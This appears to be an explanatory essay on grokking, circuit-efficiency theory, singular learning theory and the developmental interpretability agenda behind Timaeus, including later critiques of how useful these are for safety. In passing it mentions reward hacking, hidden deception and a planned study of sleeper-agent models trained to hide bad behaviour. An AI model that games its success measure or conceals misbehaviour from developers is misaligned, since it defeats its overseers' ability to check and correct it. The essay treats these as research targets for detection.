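In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network switches from memorising to a general method because a memorised solution gets more complicated with every example it stores, while a general method does not. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), by Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a theory that makes predictions.

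Training with weight decay minimises

prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖, the parameter norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its prediction loss by raising the logit of the correct answer. That usually takes larger weights, which the second term penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, gradient descent can reduce the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

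On this theory, grokking requires three conditions: the network has one circuit that generalises and one that memorises, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. The team built a simulation from two fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths, and it grokked when all three conditions were met. The test loss never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables were equally quick to learn.

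Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. Memorising 4,000 sums takes larger weights than memorising 400, while the trigonometric method costs the same for either. Memorising should therefore be more efficient on very small datasets and generalising on large ones, with a crossover at some critical dataset size. The argument resembles the one about solutions A and B in singular learning theory, where more data also tips the balance between two solutions, but it measures complexity by parameter norm instead of λ. (Later work, such as Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, uses λ.)

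Varma and colleagues first tested the claim about efficiency. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised because they contain no pattern to generalise from. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce a given logit, but networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method did not.

Their second prediction was new. It concerned a network that has already grokked and is then trained further on a small part of the same data. If this smaller dataset is below the critical size, memorising is now the more efficient solution, and the network should go back to it, even though it already gets these examples right. The team found this effect and named it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero once the remaining dataset was small enough. The change was sharp, and it came at almost the same dataset size whatever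 the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. Nine other tasks gave broadly similar results.

The theory also allows for semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but only to a mediocre level. This might happen near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient and a network could end up with a mixture of them. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six clearly semi-grokked, and one that the paper illustrates settled at 83% test accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking because, as the paper acknowledges, the theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking, so a failure to find it would have been only weak evidence against the theory.

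Another weakness is that the critical size is not a single number. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with some 2,000 examples, while networks that were ungrokking settled at that level with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified. Their account also relies on weight decay, which the main example of Power and colleagues did not use. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect by itself, and accept that their explanation is incomplete without that effect. Even so, the theory passed a harder test than fitting known curves, because it correctly predicted a phenomenon nobody had reported and specified what that phenomenon should and should not depend on.

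The main text makes no argument about safety. Ungrokking could support one, since it shows that further training on a narrow dataset can destroy a general solution without any sign in the training accuracy. However, Varma and colleagues describe ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have studied since 1989. Their contribution is to predict when ungrokking will happen.

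### Rival accounts of the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and found the trigonometric method in every one that generalised properly. Other groups soon found that networks can learn other methods too. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods of modular addition. The clock is the trigonometric method, which adds numbers by rotation, and the pizza is a different procedure that also places numbers on circles. The paper reports that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can decide which one it learns, and that some networks run several in parallel.

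The disagreement about permutations is sharper. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, extends the trigonometric account to other mathematical groups, with matrices in place of rotations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports a different algorithm in networks that had learned to combine permutations, based on subgroups and shifted copies of them called cosets. Both analyses rely on detailed study of tiny networks whose task the researchers understood completely.

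### The case for safety relevance

Nanda and Lieberum's post has a section on alignment relevance, where Nanda says that his goal is to do research that helps align powerful AI systems, but that he really did this project because he was on holiday and got "extremely nerd-sniped, so this is all post-hoc reasoning". When a commenter called it some of the most significant alignment work in recent years, Nanda replied that he would not put it in that category. The FTX regrantor program, a philanthropic grant program, supported the project. The project is therefore a mixed case on the test of purpose. Nanda cared about alignment and had philanthropic funding, but he chose the problem out of curiosity and worked out the safety reasons later.

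He later described the main result as "proving that mechanistic interpretability is actually possible". If people are ever to check a model's goals by looking inside it, they need to know that such inspection can give correct answers. A toy task is a sensible place to find out, because researchers know the correct output for each of the 12,769 inputs and can test any explanation against all of them.

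The results support this reason best. Few explanations of a neural network have been as specific or survived as many attempts to break them. But the ground truth is only the answer to each sum, and there is no independent record of how a network reaches it. This matters because two explanations of the same kind of network can each look well supported, as the disagreement over permutations shows. Nanda also admits in his review that he picked, partly by accident, a problem where interpretability was unusually easy. He thinks people overrate the work, and in particular take too much interest in the algorithm and in grokking itself.

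Such a demonstration is also valuable well beyond alignment. Nanda and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2023, a general machine-learning conference, which listed it among its top 25%. The paper took its central idea, hidden progress measures, from theoretical work that Barak and colleagues had done in 2022 on a different toy problem. By March 2023, as Varma and colleagues point out, Merrill and colleagues had reported similar results on that same problem, with a small subnetwork growing as the network grokked. Someone else would probably have shown before long that gradual changes underlie grokking. The full trigonometric account might have taken longer, because it drew heavily on methods that Nanda had learned at Anthropic.

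The paper itself says its work is relevant to safety for a different reason, that sudden changes in a model can be dangerous. Its introduction cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that increasing a model's parameters by as little as 30% can lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the measure of success instead of doing the task. If some internal quantity rose smoothly before such a change, developers could use it to predict the change.

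The experiments support part of this. In one case, a smooth internal change preceded a sudden external one, and the researchers could say what the internal change consisted of. The experiments do not include a forecast, and Nanda and colleagues write that "we lack a general notion of criticality" that would predict when the jump will come. The set-up also contains nothing that corresponds to misbehaviour. The sudden change was an improvement, and the study concerns learning in general. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Grokking*, call modular arithmetic the "fruit fly" of this research but still consider the existing studies mostly descriptive rather than predictive.

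A warning system would also need progress measures that work before anyone has seen the finished circuit. The paper's two measures do not, because both require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, notes that researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to copies of the network saved earlier in training.

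A footnote in the 2023 paper describes a partial fix. There are only 56 distinct frequencies, so one can compute the excluded loss for each and take the highest, without knowing which frequencies the network will choose. The resulting curves were broadly similar. Someone who had reverse-engineered one network could use this version to monitor the next one as it trained. It still assumes that the network's solution is made of waves. A good mathematician might guess that for modular addition, and Nanda and Lieberum mention a friend who came up with the algorithm independently. Nobody has a comparable guess about the form that deception would take inside a language model. Using the same procedure for deception would require a deceptive model that somebody had already understood, and then a second model that deceived people by the same mechanism. The second requirement is hard to meet if small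 changes in settings can lead to a different algorithm even for addition.

At the other extreme, the sum of squared weights can be computed without any knowledge of the circuit. It fell smoothly throughout circuit formation, thousands of epochs before the test loss moved. But a falling sum shows only that the network's weights are shrinking, so a developer could not use it to predict what the network was about to learn. Nanda and colleagues concluded that larger models would need automated analysis and progress measures that do not depend on the task. Later in 2023, the developmental interpretability programme set out to find something close to these task-independent measures.

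## The developmental interpretability agenda of 2023

In 2023 researchers connected singular learning theory to alignment, some starting from the theory and others from alignment. Murfet told Filan, the host of AXRP, that the Melbourne group had first asked what it could learn about deep learning from the theory and had turned to alignment more recently. Jesse Hoogland, a physics graduate who had co-founded a health-technology company, started from alignment, joining SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with Evan Hubinger as mentor.

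In February 2023, Hoogland attacked most existing theory of deep learning in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (Hoogland, 2023). Much of the field proves bounds, which are guarantees that a network's error on new data stays below some figure. Hoogland complained that for networks of any interest these bounds are vacuous, meaning so high that they rule nothing out. He also complained that they tend to describe everything a network could learn, rather than explain why training picks the solutions it does. Singular learning theory seemed more promising because it deals with individual solutions and connects their structure to the behaviour of the whole model.

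The brief case for alignment was that a good theory might help researchers build interpretability tools, choose better experiments, and find a common language for theorists and experimenters. All three benefits would be useful to any science of deep learning. Hoogland also warned that a good theory could speed up capabilities progress, and that even a useless one could draw talented people away from more urgent problems. Commenters were not convinced that this particular theory deserved special attention. Ege Erdil wanted it to predict things nobody had observed yet, and another commenter pointed out that it could not yet predict non-trivial properties of real networks. Hoogland agreed that the evidence was still to come, in later posts.

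A call for a two-week meeting, *Singularities against the Singularity*, followed in April with a more specific offer of tools for detecting phase transitions during training. The meeting began on 19 June with a week of online tutorials, and the participants then gathered in Berkeley for talks. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) wrote that understanding how knowledge forms inside an AI system "will not solve AI alignment on its own", though significant progress would probably need radical breakthroughs in that area.

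### The theory of impact

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out the agenda on 12 July. It proposed to understand a network one phase transition at a time, much as developmental biologists explain an animal by studying how its embryo develops. Murfet was one of the four authors.

The 2023 agenda had two main examples. One was the induction head, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Researchers at Anthropic had found that induction heads form during a short period of training, while the model rapidly gets better at using earlier text. The other was a family of tiny networks that store more features than they have dimensions, known as superposition.

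Put as steps, their theory of impact is:

1. Much of the important structure in a network forms in phase transitions during training.
2. Researchers detect these transitions with quantities from singular learning theory, such as the learning coefficient, and locate each one in a subset of the weights.
3. People who evaluate a model or reverse-engineer its circuits then know when and where to look, which makes safety checks cheaper.
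4. Ideally, developers change the training so that bad values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness never form, or stop the run when they detect such a transition.

Years later the survey Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* still gives much the same account.

The agenda connects to alignment through interpretability. Hoogland and colleagues observed that many alignment proposals depend on being able to detect deception, read a model's plans, or tell whether it knows that it is in training. Singular learning theory would show where to apply tools that do these things, but it does none of them itself, so step 3 needs such tools to exist already. The learning coefficient is a single number, so a rise in it does not show what the model has learned. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet know how to invent finer measures.

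In October, Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, who also co-wrote the agenda, were nonetheless confident about step 2. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, they described Lau and colleagues' methods for estimating the local learning coefficient as the first generation of such detectors, and expected them to become a standard part of the alignment toolkit.

The agenda's stated reason for studying phase transitions was that enough structure forms in them to make them a good way to organise interpretability. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that this understated the case for studying them. While a network stays within one phase, it changes slowly enough that observers can extrapolate its behaviour, but extrapolation fails at a phase transition. Transitions therefore matter most for safety, even if they account for only a small part of what the network learns.

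Wentworth's argument relies on a weaker version of step 1 than the agenda does, since only the dangerous surprises have to come from transitions. But it assumes that slow changes are visible from outside. The network that learned addition modulo 113 is a counterexample, since its losses showed almost no sign that a circuit was forming. A model could acquire a bad goal just as gradually, with no change in its behaviour until much later.

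Step 4 also depends on timing, because developers can abort a run once a transition is under way, but to prevent a structure from forming they need a warning beforehand. Mikhail Samin, another commenter, asked whether researchers expected to look at a network and see which algorithm it was going to grok. Murfet replied that training and test performance lag behind a transition and that the learning coefficient seemed to move earlier, at least in the toy models of superposition. Murfet did not know whether it would move early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

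### The mundane aim and the profound one

Hoogland and colleagues divide their hopes into "mundane" and "profound" forms. The mundane hope is to carry out the steps above: notice that a network's structure has changed, find the weights involved, and work out how the change fits in with what the network already computes. This could succeed even if researchers never understood the network as a whole.

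The agenda's profound aim is to understand the whole network as a kind of program, by analogy with logic. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof built from axioms by fixed rules is also a program, so a record of the program's construction is the program itself. Similarly, the full history of a network's phase transitions might serve as a transcript of its construction, with each transition in the role of a rule. The transcript would give the program's form, and the facts the network learned during training would give its content.

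If this worked, it would come close to what people hope for from mechanistic interpretability in general. In 2023 it was an analogy supported by some preliminary mathematics for a different class of learning machines. The profound aim also depends much more on step 1, because a transcript missing most of its lines is not enough to reconstruct a program, whereas a detector that catches half of the important changes could still be useful.

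### Two senses of "phase transition"

Both aims rest on the conjecture that most of the sudden changes deep learning researchers call phase transitions are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. The agenda describes the scientific status of the changes seen in training as "unclear". In physics, a phase transition happens to a large collection of particles, or to a probability distribution over their possible states. A training run is a single point moving through parameter space, like a single particle, and physicists have no notion of a phase transition for one.

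The agenda's proponents still expect a connection between the two kinds of change because the shape of the loss determines both where gradient descent goes and where the posterior concentrates. This common cause is a reason to look for a relation, but it doesn't establish how close the relation is. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that the step from one to the other still had no rigorous justification.

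A commenter on Timaeus's founding announcement in October complained that people often write "phase transition" when all they have observed is an S-shaped loss curve, with a plateau, a sudden drop and another plateau. Such a curve can arise merely because several parts of a network are useless until all of them are roughly right. The commenter suspected that this happened with induction heads.

Two weights are enough to produce the effect. Suppose that a model outputs a × b, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny, neither has much reason to grow. If they start out equal and the steps are very small, the product p = ab follows the equation

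dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

which is the equation of logistic growth, the standard S-shaped curve. If both weights start at 0.01, the loss takes 2.3 units of time to creep down from 0.50 to 0.49. By time 5.7 it has dropped to 0.005. The rule for training is the same throughout, and the shape of the loss never changes.

Murfet answered by distinguishing two senses of the term, following the paper by Chen and colleagues. The definitions use critical points, which are settings of the weights at which the slope of the loss is zero.

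| | Dynamical phase transition | Bayesian phase transition |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | One network during training | Most of the posterior probability |
| What it moves with | Training steps | The number of examples, n |
| Definition | The run is mainly under the influence of one critical point, then of another | The posterior shifts suddenly from one region of parameter space to another at a critical sample size |
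| How researchers find it | They record the run, often starting from an S-shaped loss curve | They compare the loss and local learning coefficient of the two solutions |

The two-weight model undergoes a dynamical transition, because it starts near the critical point a = b = 0 and ends at another, where ab = 1. Its loss curve does not show whether a Bayesian learner would make a similar jump.

Murfet proposed a test for whether a Bayesian transition underlies a dynamical one. Training normally moves towards lower loss. If the new solution also has a higher local learning coefficient than the old one, then for large enough n there is an underlying Bayesian transition. The coefficient has to rise because otherwise the posterior would not concentrate around the old solution first. In the earlier example, it concentrated around A first only because B, though more accurate, had the higher λ.

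This makes part of the conjecture testable, since researchers can estimate both coefficients. But a positive result shows only that a Bayesian learner would also move from A to B at some sample size, not that the training run moved for the same reason. Gradient descent might have moved to B because doing so lowered the loss. In October 2023, Murfet held that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy networks, but that one could be "reasonably confident" they exist.

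The distinction also weakens one of the agenda's arguments for phase transitions. Hoogland and colleagues hoped that different networks would develop similar structures, and linked this to universality in physics, where very different materials behave identically near certain transitions. That kind of universality occurs in second-order transitions, in which the state changes continuously. Murfet replied that the posterior's jump is a first-order transition, like water freezing. The physics of second-order transitions therefore gives little reason to expect similar structures here, though networks may well develop them.

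### How it could fail

The authors listed four "axes of failure":

- *Too infrequent*: only a small share of the important structure forms in phase transitions, and almost everything else builds up gradually.
- *Too frequent*: transitions happen almost constantly somewhere in the weights, and researchers have no good way to pick out the ones that matter.
- *Too large*: many transitions involve most of the network, so researchers have to interpret the whole thing again each time.
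- *Too isolated*: structures do form in transitions, but researchers cannot fit them together into an account of the finished model.

The first would undermine step 1, though by Wentworth's argument a few transitions could still be worth catching. The second and third would make it useless to know when and where to look. The fourth would mainly hurt the profound aim, since a developer could act on an alarming transition without knowing how it fits with the others.

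The agenda cites two kinds of evidence against the third. In some experiments, networks learned well even though researchers confined their training to a few directions in parameter space. This is weaker support than it looks, because a single direction can involve every weight in the network. Researchers can also often delete many of a network's weights without much harm, which bears more directly on whether a structure occupies only part of the network.

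In the discussion of Timaeus's announcement, a member of the group also suggested that the big transitions might be obvious without new theory, while all the ones that matter for alignment might be too small to find without enormous computing power or much more sophisticated ideas.

These are all ways the science could fail. The list omits the possibility that the science succeeds but safety does not improve, for example because developers use the detectors mainly to train more capable models.

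### Six months of checks

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposed starting with six months of "sanity checks". The researchers would finish their analysis of the toy models of superposition, then do the same for induction heads. Next, they would take a range of networks, from vision to code, already known to contain particular circuits, and look for transitions in each using the losses, the learning coefficient and a related quantity, the singular fluctuation. They would save copies of each network at those transitions, reverse-engineer the copies, and compare the results with the circuits in the finished network. New tools would come in a second phase.

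These were sensible checks of steps 1 and 2, and the authors promised that by the end they would know whether the approach was viable. (In February 2024 Timaeus concluded that it was, as a way to do interpretability.) None of the checks involved deception, bad values or a decision about a real training run. The post's unit of work is a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference or academic journal. Papers expose the claims to outside experts, as one of Hoogland's critics had recommended in February 2023, but a group could publish many papers without anyone learning whether steps 3 and 4 work.

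A footnote in the agenda credits Naomi Saphra, whose earlier post, *Interpretability Creationism*, made much the same proposal to study networks as they develop. Saphra advised anyone analysing a trained model to repeat the analysis on copies saved earlier in training, which several research groups had already released for their language models. The footnote also cites a 2022 call by Teehan and colleagues for research on how functional units emerge in language models. Another footnote, on the analogy with proofs and programs, acknowledges a debt to the mathematician René Thom's work on the growth of biological form.

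When a commenter raised the resemblance to Saphra's proposal, Hoogland replied that the main difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as singular learning theory describes them. This matters for the test of addition because other researchers were already studying saved copies of networks without the theory, so the agenda's distinctive contribution depended on the conjecture. If the conjecture was false, the rest of the agenda would be close to what Saphra had recommended to everyone.

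### The founding of Timaeus

On 22 October 2023, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus, a research organisation. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Timaeus listed Murfet, who had established the research agenda, as research director. Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor, became an adviser and was one of the main backers of its first grant, $142,000 through Manifund.

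The founders defined Timaeus by its goal, breakthroughs in technical alignment, and described singular learning theory and developmental interpretability as their current means. They said that neither was guaranteed to succeed and that they had other ideas from mathematics and science to draw on. Timaeus therefore differs on the test of purpose from Watanabe, who developed the theory for statistics, and from Nanda, who worked out the safety case for the grokking project afterwards. The founders also promised evaluations based on an understanding of the model's internals, which goes a little further than the July post.

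Timaeus had a second route to impact that did not depend on phase transitions. The founders thought alignment was short of senior researchers, and that mathematicians, physicists and biologists would join if offered concrete problems close to their own subjects. Even if singular learning theory turned out to be useless for safety, it could bring in people who would later do something useful. Whether it did so depends on what the recruits went on to study, and a mathematician who arrives to work on learning coefficients may stay with that topic.

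The founders acknowledged that progress in the theory, or the outreach itself, might accelerate AI capabilities. They promised to have institutional safeguards in place by the end of the research sprint. When a commenter asked about secrecy, the team replied that it did not publish by default and decided project by project, but saw no significant risk in the projects it was then prioritizing.

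## Objections and replies, 2023 to 2025

The alignment researcher Joar Skalse had studied why neural networks generalise before attending the Berkeley meeting in June 2023. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), posted four weeks after Timaeus's launch, accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain generalisation in neural networks. The objection matters because the first way learning theory is supposed to help alignment is by predicting which of many equally accurate solutions training will find.

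### Whether the theory explains generalisation

Skalse's puzzle arises only with limited data, because classical theory already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved learner with unlimited data will get close to the best function it can express. A network with 500,000 parameters generalises well after training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, but Skalse expects a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to do badly. A commenter replied that polynomials often improve too as they gain terms beyond the number needed for a perfect fit, so the contrast may be less stark.

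Skalse calls the rule that turns each setting of the parameters into a function the parameter-function map. The argument then runs:

1. To explain how a learner generalises, we must understand its inductive bias.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner depends on its prior and its parameter-function map.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.
4. So the theory cannot explain generalisation.

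Step 3 is false as written. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map. Anyone who calculates λ for a network has to use that network's map. But a weaker version of the step is true. The free energy formula and the λ/n law take the same form for every map that meets their conditions, including maps that generalise badly from realistic amounts of data, so the general theorems can't show what is special about neural networks. Only calculations for particular architectures could do that, and Murfet could list just a few, for simple networks.

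### The polynomial example

Skalse supported the argument with a learner that has 15 parameters and fits polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

In Skalse's example, the only training example is the point (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant function 1 is intuitively the simplest. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that learning will therefore favor a complicated function over a simple one.

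The claim about λ does not hold. If every input is x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes that sum, so the solutions form a smooth surface, and λ = 1/2 at each solution.

Suppose instead that the inputs take at least five different values. Two polynomials of degree four then make the same predictions only if all five coefficients match. For a fixed target function, the excess loss is, up to constant factors, the sum of the five squared errors in the coefficients. The coefficients use separate parameters, so their contributions to λ add.

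- If the target for a coefficient is 0, the error is a squared product such as (θ₂θ₃)². This has λ = 1/2, and its multiplicity m is the number of parameters in the product.
- If the target is 1, the error is an expression such as (θ₂θ₃ − 1)². No factor can be zero near a solution, so the solutions form a smooth surface, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

Every coefficient contributes 1/2 in both cases, so λ = 5/2 for all the functions, and only the multiplicity can distinguish them. For a sum of five parts, the multiplicity is the total of the parts' multiplicities minus four.

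Skalse changed the example after Murfet questioned it, and the change reverses the result. In the version commenters quoted, the constant term was a single parameter and the coefficient of x⁴ was a product of five parameters. Murfet compared x⁴ with the zero function and was not sure which had the lower λ.

| Version | Target | Multiplicities for the products of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 parameters | λ | m |
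|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted by commenters | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5/2 | 11 |
| Quoted by commenters | x⁴ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| Revised | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| Revised | x⁴ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5/2 | 11 |

When λ is equal, the higher multiplicity gives the lower free energy. The version that commenters quoted therefore favours the simple function, 0, which is the opposite of what Skalse wanted. The revised version does favour x⁴, but only through the smaller log log n term. It does so because a product of several numbers is usually close to zero. A product of five numbers drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 lies within 0.01 of zero about 51% of the time, compared with 1% for a single number. A learner whose constant term is a product of five parameters is therefore biased towards a small constant term.

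The example fails as stated, but the general point is correct, and a two-parameter learner proves it. Let f(x) = φx⁴ + θ³. When the target is 1, the excess loss near the solution behaves like a sum of two squares, so λ = 1. When the target is x⁴, the constant term contributes θ⁶ to the loss, which adds only 1/6 to λ, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The more complicated function has the lower λ only because the constant term is written as θ³.

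Murfet did not dispute this. The intuitive notion of simplicity is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function, whereas λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct setting of a particular model's parameters. Murfet agreed that one could build a learner in which this refinement takes a lot of information near 0 and little near x². Skalse concluded that he and Murfet had no technical disagreement.

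### What the theory still has to explain

Murfet then separated two questions that people had conflated. The first is how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, given that BIC penalises every parameter. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering this, apart from gaps such as the difference between the posterior and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the kinds of data people care about. Murfet thought the existing results were far from answering this, and Skalse replied that the lack of an answer was exactly the criticism.

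Murfet still thought the theory had made the problem more manageable. If we draw a single parameter setting from the posterior, its expected loss on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit to the data varies across the posterior. To explain why networks generalise, it would be enough to explain why L₀, λ and ν are all low when networks learn from natural data. Murfet did not have such an explanation.

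Other commenters suggested reasons why low λ and simplicity might go together in networks, even if they don't in polynomials. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the network's parameters can move the joint between them without changing the function. A function with fewer bends leaves more joints free to move. Another commenter imagined a learner with four hidden units and data generated by a network with three. The spare unit gives the learner's parameters some freedom to vary, which they would lose if the data required all four units.

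Skalse agreed that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. But to conclude that networks generalise, one also has to assume that small networks describe the real world well, and Watanabe's theorems don't imply that.

Skalse prefers a two-part explanation. If someone picks a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls exponentially with the function's complexity, and gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the training data. Together these make a simple function likely, and λ plays no role. A commenter found a gap in this account too. Complex functions can take up only a little of the parameter space under any map that is simple to describe, including polynomials. This leaves unexplained why neural networks give so much more room to useful simple functions, a question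 Murfet also could not answer.

Skalse also doubted that the most singular points dominate the posterior in practice. For example, the loss min(|x|, |y|) is zero along two crossing lines, as w₁²w₂² is. For w₁²w₂², the crossing produces the logarithm in the volume law and gradually comes to dominate. For min(|x|, |y|), the area within tolerance ε, inside the same square as before, is 8ε − 4ε², which has no logarithm. A small region around the crossing holds only about twice as much of this area as a region of equal size elsewhere on the lines. The theorems don't cover this loss because it has sharp creases, but the loss of a ReLU network can have them too. Murfet replied that the formulas had worked surprisingly well in toy models with few examples, but that it was an open question whether they would do so for language models.

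The exchange also corrected a misunderstanding of the theory within the alignment field. Murfet had met people, at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere, who believed that it had explained why neural networks generalise, and Murfet accepted that Skalse's criticism of the messaging was fair. For the time being, Murfet saw the theory as useful for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure instead. Skalse agreed that it might help there, and would not have been surprised if it produced a good account of grokking. This is a real retreat for alignment, because a developer who wants to know whether training will produce an honest model or one that only pretends to be honest needs to know which solutions neural networks in particular tend to learn.

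### Correct predictions and useful ones

In July 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, raised a different objection in a comment on a beginner's guide, *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024). Greenblatt said he knew little about the subject, but could not think of any application that was both plausible and considerably useful.

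The guide cited experiments on small networks as evidence that the theory was useful in practice. In one, researchers used the local learning coefficient to find stages in the training of a small language model. Greenblatt pointed out that they could have tested the model's abilities directly at each stage. Such experiments show that the theory makes correct and non-trivial predictions, but to show that it is useful, they would have to resemble a case where direct testing is not possible. A defender of the theory in the same discussion agreed that it had not yet revealed anything deep about a real trained model that other methods could not have found.

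Greenblatt also doubted that detecting phase transitions would help with dangerous behaviour. He expected the behaviours that matter to be spread across a large share of a model's parameters. A model might learn them gradually, or through a huge number of tiny transitions that blur together. This objection combines two failures listed in the 2023 agenda, transitions that are too frequent and transitions that are too large. Murfet took the point seriously and answered that forthcoming work would measure the coefficient for separate parts of a network.

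Murfet's main reply was that singular learning theory matters to alignment for the same reason Bayesian statistics does. Many different models can reach the same low loss and the same high scores on safety tests, and someone has to work out which of them does what its developers intended. λ is an obvious quantity to study because it affects how much posterior probability each of several equally accurate solutions receives. The experiments were meant to show that researchers can measure λ in large networks and that it reflects something real, so they needed cases where researchers could check the answer by other means. Applications to alignment would follow, including a planned study of "sleeper agents", models trained to hide bad behaviour.

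This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, because an instrument that gives wrong results on cases people can check should not be trusted on cases they can't. But it doesn't answer Greenblatt's objection, since a well-tested instrument may still have no use.

Murfet also offered a subtler prediction, made in mid-2023, that training would include stages where the loss stays roughly flat while λ falls, because a lower λ alone can reduce a solution's free energy. By 2024 the Melbourne and Timaeus researchers had found one such stage in language models and two in small transformers trained on linear regression. Murfet argued that the loss curve would not have revealed these changes, and that researchers would not have known which of thousands of other possible measurements to trust. This partly answers Greenblatt, because the theory led researchers to look for something they might otherwise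 have missed. However, they only partly understood what was changing inside the networks, so developers could not yet act on the finding.

The two also disagreed about fundamental science in general. Greenblatt was more sceptical of research without a clear path to making AI safer. He thought people especially suited to the theory should do some work on it, and that the current level of investment was perhaps a bit high but not crazy. Another commenter defended fundamental work, arguing that few other approaches could support strong claims about a model before it finishes training, which matters if a model could be dangerous during training or testing.

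Murfet, a mathematician, felt that the theory had already covered most of the distance from pure mathematics to practice, but conceded that "the pudding has yet to arrive". He asked what would change Greenblatt's mind, and whether it would help if the theory yielded non-trivial results about what instruction fine-tuning and RLHF do to models and experiments confirmed them. Greenblatt answered that interesting predictions, or a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, would shift his view a lot even if they covered only some cases, and he called this a reasonable goal.

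Predicting the effects of alignment methods such as RLHF is a useful test because both sides accepted it in advance and developers use these methods. It is easier to pass than the test of whether developers use the research, since researchers could correctly predict an effect of RLHF without any developer changing how they apply it. Such a prediction would still be better evidence than another correct prediction about a toy network.

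### Kosoy's two missing pieces

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on another mathematical approach to alignment, reviewed the agenda of Hoogland and colleagues more favourably around December 2024. She called it one of the most interesting in the field because it tries to understand deep learning directly, using a powerful mathematical tool and balancing theory with experiment.

Kosoy was not convinced that phase transitions should be the central focus, and would have chosen generalisation instead. Alignment methods have to keep working in situations that the training data did not cover, so researchers need to know what conditions guarantee this, or at least rule out catastrophic failures. She also hoped that a sufficiently universal theory could help define human values because, in her view, people's behaviour comes from their values through a learning process that generalises in a similar way. She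 was therefore prioritising the question that Murfet had set aside a year earlier.

Kosoy argued that singular learning theory lacks two things. The first is an explanation of what distinguishes real network architectures from arbitrary singular models, which is essentially what Skalse had asked for. Kosoy suggested looking for a relation between λ in particular architectures and other measures of simplicity. The second is a link between ideal Bayesian inference and SGD. Perhaps some geometric quantity controls how long a practical algorithm takes to approach the posterior, much as λ controls how much data a Bayesian learner needs. Kosoy wrote that if researchers found both, singular learning theory would be the theory for understanding deep learning.

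### How Bayesian is gradient descent?

Skalse thought the gap between SGD and Bayesian inference was small, and Murfet thought it was larger. Skalse based his view on *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which he co-wrote. The paper estimates how often networks trained by SGD to fit all their training examples end up at a particular function, and compares this with that function's posterior probability. The two correlated well across several standard networks and datasets. The paper concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", with smaller differences remaining.

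Much of the later work tests the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes it as the idea that, apart from the loss, which networks gradient descent produces depends mainly on the relative volumes of different regions of parameter space. If that were true, a theory based on volume could describe real training quite well.

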